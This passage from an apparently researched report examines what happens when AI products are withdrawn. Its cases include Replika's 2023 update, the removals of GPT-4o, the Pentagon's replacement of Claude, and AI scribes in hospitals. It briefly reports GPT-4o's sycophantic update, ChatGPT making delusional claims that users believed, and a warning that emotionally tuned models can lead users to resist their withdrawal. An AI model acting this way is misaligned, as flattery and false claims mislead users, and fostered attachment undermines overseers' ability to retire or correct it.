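Their own trial gives a rough idea of the pace. Judging by how far apart the first two phases were, the inexperienced doctors did about 100 colonoscopies a year that counted towards the trial, and the experienced ones about 400. The true numbers were probably higher, because the trial left out some screening examinations. Suppose a hospital also needs three months to recruit a qualified doctor who has never done a colonoscopy:

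| Colonoscopies per year | Time to reach 325 | Time to reach 539 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 13 months | 19 months |
| 100 | 3 years 6 months | 5 years 8 months |

The times include the three months of recruitment but not the years of medical school before it. A hospital that can hire a trained endoscopist from elsewhere needs only those three months. The Norwegian results suggest that a doctor whose skill has only faded should need much less practice than a beginner.

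AI doesn't currently replace endoscopists, because a person still has to move the camera, but the same arithmetic applies to any occupation in which people need several hundred supervised cases to become competent. One employer can avoid most of the wait by hiring from another, as Klarna could. If many employers have let their experts go and then lose their AI in the same week, the pace of retraining depends on how many experts are left to supervise. An expert who can supervise two trainees at a time, for 19 months each, would train about six people in five years.

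## Users' attachment to AI personas: Replika and GPT-4o

Withdrawing a model can hurt users even when an equal or better one replaces it immediately. Suppose a man has ended each day for a year by talking to the same chatbot. He knows its tone and its jokes, and he has told it a lot about his divorce. The new model may be more accurate, but it writes differently, and he may not feel like confiding in it.

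A user whose old chatbot is replaced immediately by a new model never goes a day without a working model, so his interruption loss is close to zero. He may spend a few evenings trying to make the new model write like the old one, which is a migration cost. If he can't, he permanently loses the old chatbot's persona, the character it seemed to have in conversation.

Users disagree about whether a persona can outlast its product. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes Jaime Banks's research on the shutdown of the companion app Soulmate. Some users thought their companion could be moved and tried to recreate it on another service, while others thought it existed only in that app and grieved for it as a death.

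### Replika's update of February 2023

Replika is a companion app made by the American company Luka. Users set up a chatbot as a friend, partner or mentor and can customise its looks and personality. Basic conversation was free. A subscription, which included erotic role-play, cost $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life. Roughly half of the users were in a romantic relationship with their chatbot, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024).

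Some users were strongly attached to Replika well before 2023. Laestadius and colleagues studied 582 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2021 and found people who felt their Replika had needs of its own that they had to attend to. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts that some had told it secrets they had told no human.

On February 2, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to immediately stop processing the data of users in Italy. It objected that Replika didn't check users' ages and could give children sexual replies. Silicon UK's *Italian Regulator Bans AI Chatbot Replika Over Data Concerns* reports that some users had complained in late 2022 of unwanted sexual comments, even in the free version. Luka had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue.

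The order covered only Italy, but Luka removed erotic role-play for everyone. Chatbots that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject". Luka hadn't warned its users, who didn't know why this had happened or how long it would last. Some wrote on Reddit that they were in crisis, and the forum's moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

On March 24, seven weeks after the change, Luka let people who had signed up before February 1 return to their original Replika, including the erotic role-play. Newer users didn't get this option, so the compromise didn't let anyone new become attached to the role-play.

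In June 2023 the Garante told Luka to improve its privacy policy and age checks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italy*. The Garante later fined the company €5 million, and Luka challenged the fine in court.

### What Replika's users said they had lost

De Freitas and colleagues ran five studies around this update. In the first, 101 Replika users from Reddit rated eight relationships, including those with a stranger, a close friend, a favourite brand and their Replika. They said how satisfied they were with each and how much they could count on it, and picked one of seven pairs of overlapping circles to show how close they felt. They rated Replika above a close friend on all three measures, and below only a close family member. The participants felt about as close to colleagues as they did to apps and brands, so they were probably lonelier than most people.

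In the second study, 120 users imagined losing several things for good and rated from 0 to 100 how much they would mourn each. Replika scored 64, a favourite game character 55 and a pet 75. The researchers also asked about disappointment, in case people were using "mourning" to mean annoyance. Users expected to be as disappointed by losing their favourite app as by losing Replika, but to mourn Replika more.

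The third study looked at the update itself. De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 Reddit posts about Replika from January and February 2023 and used software to classify their tone and search them for certain words:

| Reddit posts about Replika | Before February 3 | From February 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts with words suggesting mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
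| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.3%) |

The share of negative posts rose by about 11 percentage points after the update but barely changed over the same weeks of 2022, so the update very likely caused the rise. It is less clear how much the update harmed people's mental health. The software searched for phrases such as "I feel alone", which aren't a diagnosis, and fewer than one post in a hundred contained any. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had labelled as sad and found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to losing their Replika. Many people were also angry as customers, since far more mentioned refunds than mental health.

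The last two studies were experiments with users of various companion apps, most of whom didn't pay for one in the study that tested going back. Each participant imagined one update and rated how much they would mourn their original companion:

| Imagined update | Mourning (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| *Fourth study, 320 users* | |
| Companion stays the same | 8 |
| Companion stays the same, and users can go back | 16 |
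| Companion turns cold | 51 |
| Companion turns cold, but users can go back | 39 |
| *Fifth study, 302 users* | |
| Companion stays the same | 14 |
| Companion understands language much better | 21 |
| Companion can talk to more users at once, and loves over 600 of them | 40 |

The option to go back reduced mourning by about a quarter when a companion had turned cold. In the fifth study, which is closer to what happens when a better model takes over, even a companion that simply understood people better caused slightly more mourning than no change. But participants read a single paragraph about an imaginary update rather than living through one, and people are often poor judges of how they would feel about something that hasn't happened.

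### The GPT-4o update that few people missed

GPT-4o was a general-purpose model, but many people came to use it as a companion. OpenAI released it in May 2024, and it was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026).

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o and made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. A few expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, so OpenAI released it on April 24 and 25. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28 and finished about a day later. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model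 "too sycophantic and annoying", as Goldman (2025) reports.

Users seem to have protested little, even though the trial users had preferred the new version. Users had had it for less than a week, and they got back the GPT-4o they already knew. Attachment usually takes longer to form. Wu cites a 12-week study of 25 chatbot users in which relationships generally formed gradually.

### Removed on August 7, restored within days

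On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from most ChatGPT accounts. It gave no notice period, as Willison (2025) pointed out, and old conversations opened in the new model. Many users complained on Reddit. Some had lost a way of working, while others wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through depression. One student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

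Altman gave way the next day and promised that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. Over the weekend it came back behind a setting for older models, and by August 12 all paying users had it in the main menu, according to Thurrott's *ChatGPT’s Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls*. Free users didn't get it back. Altman admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on in their work had been a mistake, and said OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever retired GPT-4o.

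A fault on launch day may have made the reaction worse, because many people first tried GPT-5 when it wasn't working properly. The system that chose which version of GPT-5 should answer had broken, and Altman wrote in a post quoted by Willison that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" than it should have as a result.

GPT-4o's return was also incomplete. In September OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. People who wanted GPT-4o for those conversations could therefore still lose it partway through one.

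### The final removal in February 2026

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users only 15 days' notice. This time it kept to the date, although business and education customers could use GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3.

People who could build a chat program on the API could still use GPT-4o, though perhaps not the version they missed. The API had offered chatgpt-4o-latest, which tracked the version in ChatGPT, but OpenAI shut it down within days of the February removal. The newest version left dated from November 2024, before several changes to the model's personality.

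OpenAI justified the removal partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It didn't say how many users it was counting, so the number of people depends on an assumption:

| If the 0.1% refers to | Users counted | People choosing GPT-4o each day |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who used ChatGPT in a week | 900 million | 900,000 |
| Those who used it on a given day, if that was half of the weekly users | 450 million | 450,000 |
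| Paying users only | 59 million | 59,000 |

The 900 million and 59 million are OpenAI's figures from February 2026, and the half is a guess. Because OpenAI wrote "users" rather than "paying users", one of the first two rows is more likely. The removal therefore probably affected several hundred thousand people a day. Others may have used GPT-4o only once or twice a week.

The published percentage also understates GPT-4o's popularity among users who could choose it, because the total includes free users, who had not had that choice since August. If 450,000 paying users chose GPT-4o each day, they were about 0.8% of all paying users, which is eight times the published share but still a small minority.

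### What the protesters wrote

People who wanted GPT-4o back posted on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai collected 1,482 English posts from August 6 to 14, 2025, and two researchers read and labelled all of them. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, for example as a friend or source of comfort. About 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. More than half of the posts fitted none of the study's ten categories.

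One user, who had named their chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai thinks this belief explains why few people in the sample talked about moving to a rival. If a companion exists only in one company's model, a user can't take it elsewhere and can only press that company to bring it back.

Lai also found that posts complaining that the change was "forced" on users were especially likely to discuss users' rights. About 52% did, compared with 15% of posts with little or no complaint about lost choice. Only 31 posts used such strong language, though, so the true difference could be much smaller. Expressions of grief showed no similar pattern. A company that offers a choice might therefore avoid some of the anger, even if people still grieve.

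Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from a longer period, August 2025 to March 2026, and used GPT-4o mini to sort them into categories. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equal alternative. Only 11% mentioned personal support or a shared history of working together. OpenAI had kept users' old conversations and opened them in newer models, which may have made losing that history a less pressing concern than the change in how the model responded.

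Neither study can show how common attachment was among GPT-4o's users. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts. Wu's came from 6,270, about 1% of 450,000 daily users. Someone who tried GPT-5 and liked it had no reason to use the hashtag. People also write differently for an audience than in private, and a few enthusiasts can post a great deal. Wu's categories need further checking too, since only the labels for reasons had been tested for reliability, on 200 posts.

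### Why OpenAI gave way only once

Posting under the hashtag was higher at the second removal, in February, than at the first, in August, so the volume of protest on X can't explain why OpenAI reversed only the first.

Advance notice probably made some difference. In August, users lost GPT-4o overnight, and Altman could restore it while keeping GPT-5 as the default. By February, they had had six months to try the alternatives, and OpenAI could argue that it had given them time to adjust. But the 15 days' notice can't have helped much, because someone who hadn't wanted to leave GPT-4o in six months was unlikely to change their mind in two weeks.

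OpenAI said that falling use mattered more. When Altman restored GPT-4o, he said the company would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. But OpenAI had influenced usage by making GPT-5 the default, limiting GPT-4o to paying users and redirecting some of their conversations. A model that people have to pay for and select from a menu will lose users even if many people would have liked to keep it.

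The replacements had also improved. BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* reports that in August Altman promised to make GPT-5 warmer, though "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o". OpenAI said it had used the complaints to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it let users choose a friendlier style or adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. It changed GPT-5.2's style again three days before the removal. Most people who had missed GPT-4o's manner may have found these versions close enough, leaving a smaller group that no successor could satisfy.

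Lawsuits may have been another reason for OpenAI to hold firm. By November 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz was discussing new lawsuits over suicides together with GPT-4o's future, in an article that Wu cites. OpenAI's notice doesn't mention the lawsuits and says that retiring old models lets the company concentrate on the ones most people use. A company facing such claims would be unlikely to publicize a connection, but nothing OpenAI has published confirms one.

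Two removals of a single model are too few to separate these causes. Falling use and better replacements seem the most important, because together they meant OpenAI risked upsetting far fewer customers in February than in August.

### A real loss or a harmful attachment?

GPT-4o's defenders saw it as a source of comfort that OpenAI took away without asking them. Their distress doesn't depend on the model having feelings or understanding them. De Freitas and colleagues cite studies in which users of companion apps reported feeling less lonely, including one that found the apps reduced loneliness. Losing a chatbot that helps someone through the evenings can hurt them, even if a newer one scores higher on every test.

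Critics think the attachment itself was the harm. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Wall Street Journal analysis of 96,000 ChatGPT conversations posted online, which found dozens where the chatbot made delusional claims to people who seemed to believe them. The New York Times reported that ChatGPT briefly convinced a man he had found a formula that could take down the internet. These cases are serious, but people chose which conversations to post, so the analysis doesn't show how often this happens, and most people who grieved for GPT-4o may never have had such a conversation.

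OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. A member of its technical staff who posts as roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon, which did not calm the model's supporters.

Users' attachment may also make a model harder to control. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. This could happen even if the model had no plan to survive. A company that trains models on users' approval may end up with one that users, including those it harms, like too much to give up. The sycophantic update of April 2025 came partly from such training, and OpenAI could reverse the update easily because it acted within days.

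Both sides can be right about the same person, who may be worse off in the long run for relying on a chatbot and still suffer when it disappears. This makes it harder to judge Luka's compromise of letting existing users keep the old persona. The compromise spares them the loss, but if the persona is harmful, the most attached users will keep using it the longest.

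## AI inside government agencies and healthcare

When an AI product is withdrawn, people who work for a government agency or a hospital usually can't switch to a rival product the same day, as people who missed GPT-4o could. Their employer decides which AI products may handle its data, and it may take months to approve a new one.

### Why public bodies are slow to switch

Replacing the model itself is quick, but the work around it takes most of the time. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, which runs the US military's main intelligence platform, described replacing the model as simple.

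An agency replacing an AI model first has to buy the new one under public purchasing rules, which may mean amending a contract or holding a competition. Its security staff then have to approve the product for each kind of network, and classified networks take longest. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office there takes "months and months and months". If the old model feeds a larger system, engineers have to disconnect it from each part of that system and connect the new one.

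Public bodies also have duties that most firms don't. Agencies and hospitals must keep certain records for years, so they need to be able to read an AI product's output even after the product is gone. A hospital can't stop treating patients while it looks for another supplier, so it has to keep the old product running or have staff do the work by hand.

If an agency suddenly loses an AI product, each week of purchasing and security review for a replacement adds a week of losses from the interruption. But these reviews also slow adoption, so an agency may have less to remove than a company that let its staff use any AI products they liked.

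### How US agencies took up AI

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the US government, announced that agencies could buy a year of ChatGPT or Claude for $1. Google soon offered its models for 47 cents per agency, and xAI offered Grok for 42 cents. An agency that pays $1 for a product can still spend a great deal on connecting it to its systems and training staff, so these prices don't show how much it would cost to stop using the product.

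Agencies publish inventories of their AI "use cases". In *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office compared the inventories of 11 agencies and found that their use cases had almost doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Generative AI use cases rose from 32 to 282. But one use case can be a chatbot open to an entire department or a program that three analysts tried for a month, so the inventories are an even worse measure of dependence than surveys of firms.

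The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave its staff a chatbot called Elsa in June 2025 for tasks such as summarising reports of side effects and comparing drug labels. The news site STAT reported that Elsa was built on Anthropic's Claude. AP's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety* (2026) reports that on February 27, 2026, the Trump administration told all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. If STAT's report was correct, the order would have applied to drug reviewers as well as soldiers.

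The Pentagon's chatbot platform for unclassified work, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and had more than a million users about two months later. It added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) describes one official using the platform who refused to see any work that his or her team hadn't run through AI at least once. Another paid for Claude at home and reported doing in 20 minutes there what took four hours on government systems.

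The second official complained that GenAI.mil had no API access, couldn't work inside an inbox and couldn't be used to build agents. (Access may vary, since the platform's staff were teaching sailors to build agents in July.) A chatbot with these limits would be fairly easy to withdraw because few automated processes would stop, though staff would lose a quick way to draft and summarise.

Britain's Government Digital Service gave Microsoft's AI assistant to 20,000 civil servants for three months in late 2024, and they estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day (*Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 2025). That is about 6% of a working day, close to what American workers who use AI weekly estimate in the surveys by Bick and colleagues. An evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade, covering the same months, also found that staff reported saving time, but it found no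 robust evidence that they got more done. If they didn't get more done, taking the assistant away might annoy them without much reducing what the department produces.

### Claude in the Maven system

The Pentagon used Claude for more important work. In late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company cleared for the department's classified networks. The Pentagon began connecting Claude to Palantir's Maven Smart System around the same time, according to a press report quoted by skybrian-links. In a later court filing, Anthropic dated the department's use of Claude to March 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

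Maven collects intelligence such as satellite images and drone footage so that analysts can search and organise it. Analysts fed this material to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets, according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline. Officials also used the system to write one-page briefs for their superiors. Kahn told Scientific American that Claude worked more like a chatbot than an agent and wasn't connected to weapons.

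The dispute began when the Pentagon insisted in September 2025 that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's filing, the company agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Talks broke down, and on February 27, 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally applies to companies linked to foreign adversaries. Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reports that he gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider.

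The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. American forces used Maven and Claude to help strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report summarised in The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). One person told the reporters quoted by skybrian-links that commanders had become very dependent on the system. The person said that if Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the military to stop using it, the administration would use government powers to keep the system until it had a replacement.

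This account comes from one anonymous person, but it suggests how quickly an AI product can become too difficult for its provider to withdraw. Claude had been in Maven for about 15 months at most. The Pentagon might not have let Anthropic remove it that week, even though the Pentagon could plan to remove it over six months.

### Three deadlines and a late finish

On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. CBS News reports that the affected systems included those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors also had to stop using the products in their work for the department. This restriction was narrower than Hegseth's announcement, which barred contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", as quoted in Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*.

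Davies allowed exemptions for critical work where "no viable alternative exists". Units that wanted one had to submit a plan for managing the risk, according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). In April she issued an almost identical memo that restarted the 180 days, as Breaking Defense (2026) discovered. The Pentagon announced on October 5 that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, so how late it was depends on which deadline one uses:

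| Order | Deadline | Days late on October 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement, February 27 | August 27 | 39 |
| Davies's first memo, March 6 | September 2 | 33 |
| Davies's second memo, April 2 | September 29 | 6 |

The process took 220 days, and some of that time passed before the replacement had begun. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran off Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

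Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved by September 10. He told reporters that the rest would follow by the end of the month.

Others reacted faster. Within days of the ban, ten start-ups backed by J2 Ventures had pulled back from using Claude for defence work and begun to replace it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. On March 20 a Marine Corps colonel said in an interview that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. The start-ups had probably built less on Claude than the Pentagon had, and they didn't have to wait for approval on classified networks. Deciding not to use a model is also easier than removing one that analysts rely on during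 a war.

### Did the replacement disrupt anything?

People who know the Pentagon's systems disagree about when it stopped using Claude. Michael said in September that all the work in Maven had moved off Claude "months ago". But several people told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in the week before its October 5 announcement, for research, analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. Multiple sources also described Claude as embedded in Maven.

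The BBC's sources included former officials and contractors, some of whom may have been describing Maven as they last saw it. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had reason to make the move sound easy. Both accounts could also be right if the Claude use that remained in late September was outside Maven.

Accounts also differ on how hard the removal was. On October 11, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that Claude had "already been replaced" with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). The department had moved to models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and to open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. But Kahn told the BBC that the delay showed such products "are not just plug and play" and that removing them can be painful.

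Sankar has a commercial interest here. He also said that the ability to switch models had driven Palantir's growth, so a difficult replacement would have been bad publicity. Kahn doesn't have that interest, but the delay is weaker evidence than she suggests. The Pentagon had restarted its own removal countdown in April and was fighting a war using the model it was supposed to remove. Some commanders may have kept Claude because nobody made them give it up sooner.

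Sankar and Kahn are also talking about different costs. The Pentagon kept Claude running until its replacements worked, so analysts may never have been without a model. The loss from interruption could have been close to zero even if the migration was slow and expensive. The department doesn't seem to have published the cost of the migration.

Some of the problems with replacing Claude may be hard to notice. Kahn worried in March that analysts would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while a new model made different ones. People who used Claude in the most elaborate ways would have the most to relearn. But Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either.

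He also called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have relied on one model, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic. Using several makes the next removal easier, but it wouldn't help if none were available. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks, and now takes one person four hours. Assuming 40-hour weeks, that cuts 4,000 hours of work to four. The comparison comes from the company that sells the system, and it covers AI in general, not just language models. But if it is even roughly right, the military can swap one model for another far more easily than it could go back to planning by hand.

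The Pentagon may not have given up Claude completely. When CNBC asked Michael on November 20 whether the department used it at all, he said it didn't for "war activities" or supply chain activities, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer leaves room for other uses, though he may have been speaking loosely. In October a department spokesperson had told MeriTalk simply that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". In May Michael had described Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws, as a separate matter that the whole government was handling.

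### Two courts, two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged each action in a different court. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation, finding that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about how AI should be used.

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that on September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second law covers companies that might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court didn't require the government to show malice, only that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send out updates that changed it. The law firm, which criticizes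 the decision, points out that the same reasoning could apply to other suppliers, such as a cloud company that threatens to cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

The Pentagon can keep excluding Claude because only one of the government's two designations had to survive. Contractors may have to find and report where they use Anthropic's products in government work, including indirectly. That could be difficult for a firm whose supplier has built Claude into other software.

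On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon wouldn't have to buy Claude again, and if it did, Claude would have to be installed and approved again.

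### How an AI scribe gets into a patient's record

Doctors spend much of their working time writing notes, often in the evening. An ambient scribe is an AI product that drafts these notes from the doctor's conversation with the patient. The doctor asks the patient for permission and starts a recording, usually on a phone. Software turns the speech into text, and a language model sorts it into the sections of a medical note, such as symptoms, findings and treatment plan. The draft appears in the hospital's electronic record system, where the doctor corrects and signs it.

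If a hospital lost its AI scribe, signed notes would stay in the record, but it would lose recordings still being processed, unsigned drafts and the templates doctors had adjusted to their own style. It would need a new privacy agreement and a new connection to the record system before it could use another company's scribe.

Hospitals adopted AI scribes quickly. The Permanente Medical Group, which provides doctors for the health system Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, made one available to 10,000 doctors and other staff in October 2023. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes to Alleviate the Burden of Clinical Documentation* (Tierney and colleagues, 2024) found that 3,442 doctors had used it in 303,266 visits within ten weeks. That averages about nine visits per doctor per week, so most were still writing many of their notes themselves.

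After about a year, the group had used scribes in roughly 2.5 million visits and estimated that the scribes had saved more than 15,000 hours, which is only a little over 20 seconds per visit.

### What trials found about time and burnout

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles to one of two scribes or to none. Over two months, doctors with Nabla's scribe spent 9.5% less time on each note than those without a scribe. Microsoft's scribe made no clear difference.

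The doctors used the scribes in only about 30% of visits. If all of Nabla's time saving came from those visits, it cut the time spent on each of those notes by about a third. But doctors could choose when to use the scribe and may have picked the visits that suited it best, so using it in every visit might not triple the benefit.

AI scribes seem to reduce clinicians' burnout more than they save them time. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Improve Health Practitioner Well-Being*, Afshar and colleagues (2025) gave 66 clinicians in Wisconsin a scribe, starting on randomly chosen dates. The clinicians' scores for exhaustion and for feeling detached from other people improved.

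*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson and colleagues, 2025) reported that the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe, in a sample of 263 clinicians from six health systems. The study had no comparison group, though, and people who have just got a new tool they wanted may feel better for a while regardless of what it does.

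Doctors may value an AI scribe because it lets them look at the patient instead of the screen, even if they finish only a few minutes earlier. Withdrawing it could therefore be unpopular with doctors but barely reduce the number of patients they see. None of these trials included a period after the scribe was withdrawn, so this is untested.

### When the scribe stops working

US privacy rules already require hospitals to have a plan for failures of systems that hold patient data, including a way to keep essential work going in an emergency. During an outage, staff typically consult a read-only copy of the records and write on paper forms, and someone types the information in later.

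If an AI scribe fails while the record system still works, doctors can type or dictate their notes, as they did a few years ago. The failure is worst when a doctor discovers it at the end of a visit, has written nothing down, and has to reconstruct the conversation from memory. A clinic can reduce this risk by having doctors jot down doses and test results during the visit, though that gives up a little of the time the scribe saves.

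The harm also depends on whether the clinic has changed its timetable. Suppose an appointment takes 24 minutes including the note, so that a doctor can see 20 patients in an eight-hour day, and that a scribe saves 4 minutes per patient. One clinic leaves its timetable alone, while another shortens appointments to 20 minutes and books 24 patients. One morning the scribe fails:

| | Timetable unchanged | Shorter appointments |
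|---|---|---|
| Patients booked | 20 | 24 |
| Length of day with the scribe | 6 hours 40 minutes | 8 hours |
| Length of day without it | 8 hours | 9 hours 36 minutes |

Doctors at the first clinic lose their spare time but still finish on schedule. At the second, they have to work more than an hour and a half late or send patients home. If the AI scribe is withdrawn permanently, the clinic has to find other appointments for a sixth of its patients. A clinic that let its human scribes go is in a similar position, because it can't call them back for the afternoon.

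The trials are somewhat reassuring here. Permanente's average saving was about 20 seconds, much less than four minutes, and would free up less than seven minutes over 20 patients. Few clinics could add even one appointment in that time. But a manager might shorten appointments because of a seller's promises and leave the doctors to make up the difference in the evening.

### Diagnostic devices have recall rules

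AI that helps detect or diagnose disease, such as the software that marked possible growths in the colonoscopy studies, usually counts as a medical device. In the United States, a manufacturer that corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk generally has to report the action to the FDA within ten working days. The FDA classifies recalls by how dangerous the fault is. A recall doesn't always take the product out of use, since the manufacturer can often fix software with an update while hospitals keep using it.

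*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 FDA-authorised AI devices. Sixty of them, or about 6%, had been recalled, some more than once, and roughly 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Many faults were therefore found before hospitals had much time to become dependent on the device.

Most ambient scribes in the United States fall outside these rules because companies sell them as help with paperwork. In England, 2025 National Health Service guidance treats scribes that summarise conversations as likely medical devices. If an American clinic's scribe starts adding symptoms that patients never mentioned, the clinic has to rely on its doctors to notice the errors and on its contract to make the company tell other customers.

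## What outages and trial periods without AI show

Researchers rarely take an AI product away from people to study the effects, but the products often go down for an hour or two. People who had planned to use one then have to wait, use something else or do the work themselves.

### Why outages are useful evidence

An outage avoids the main problem with METR's second trial, in which developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Its cause has nothing to do with the users, and they don't know when it will start, so it cuts off enthusiasts and occasional users alike. Economists call this a natural experiment. Researchers can compare what people did during the outage with what they did just before and after it, or at the same time on other days.

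The method gives misleading results if the same thing causes both the outage and the change in behaviour. For example, dramatic news might send millions of people to ChatGPT and also make them buy and sell shares. If the extra traffic brought ChatGPT down, trading during the outage would look high because of the news. In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, Xiaoxue He (2026) could identify the causes of 11 of the 21 outages studied. These causes included software bugs, database faults and power failures at data centres, none of which is obviously connected to the stock market.

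### Share trading during ChatGPT outages

Stock exchanges time every trade to a fraction of a second, so economists can see whether trading changes while ChatGPT is down. *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) looked at eight outages during US trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours. Trading volume fell significantly during the outages.

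Their university, Singapore Management University, has published two figures for the fall. Chong gives roughly 10% of average volume in *Generative AI and the stock market*, while another article from the university gives roughly 6%.

The fall in trading became marked only about 30 minutes into an outage. Investors were probably using ChatGPT for research and could carry on for a while with what they already had, since trading should have dropped at once if they had been using it to place orders. The fall was larger for companies that had released news just before or during the outage, which gave investors something new to read. It was also larger for companies owned by institutions that trade often, which suggests that professionals relied on ChatGPT too.

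Xiaoxue He's study covers more outages but only retail investors, individuals who trade with their own money. The 21 outages occurred in 2023 and 2024 and lasted from 16 minutes to six and a half hours. For each one, the study compares trading in five-minute intervals with the same intervals on the previous five trading days. On March 20, 2023, for example, ChatGPT failed at 12:41 and was still down when the market closed at 16:00. The study compares that period with the same hours on March 13, 14, 16 and 17, leaving out March 15 because ChatGPT had also failed that day.

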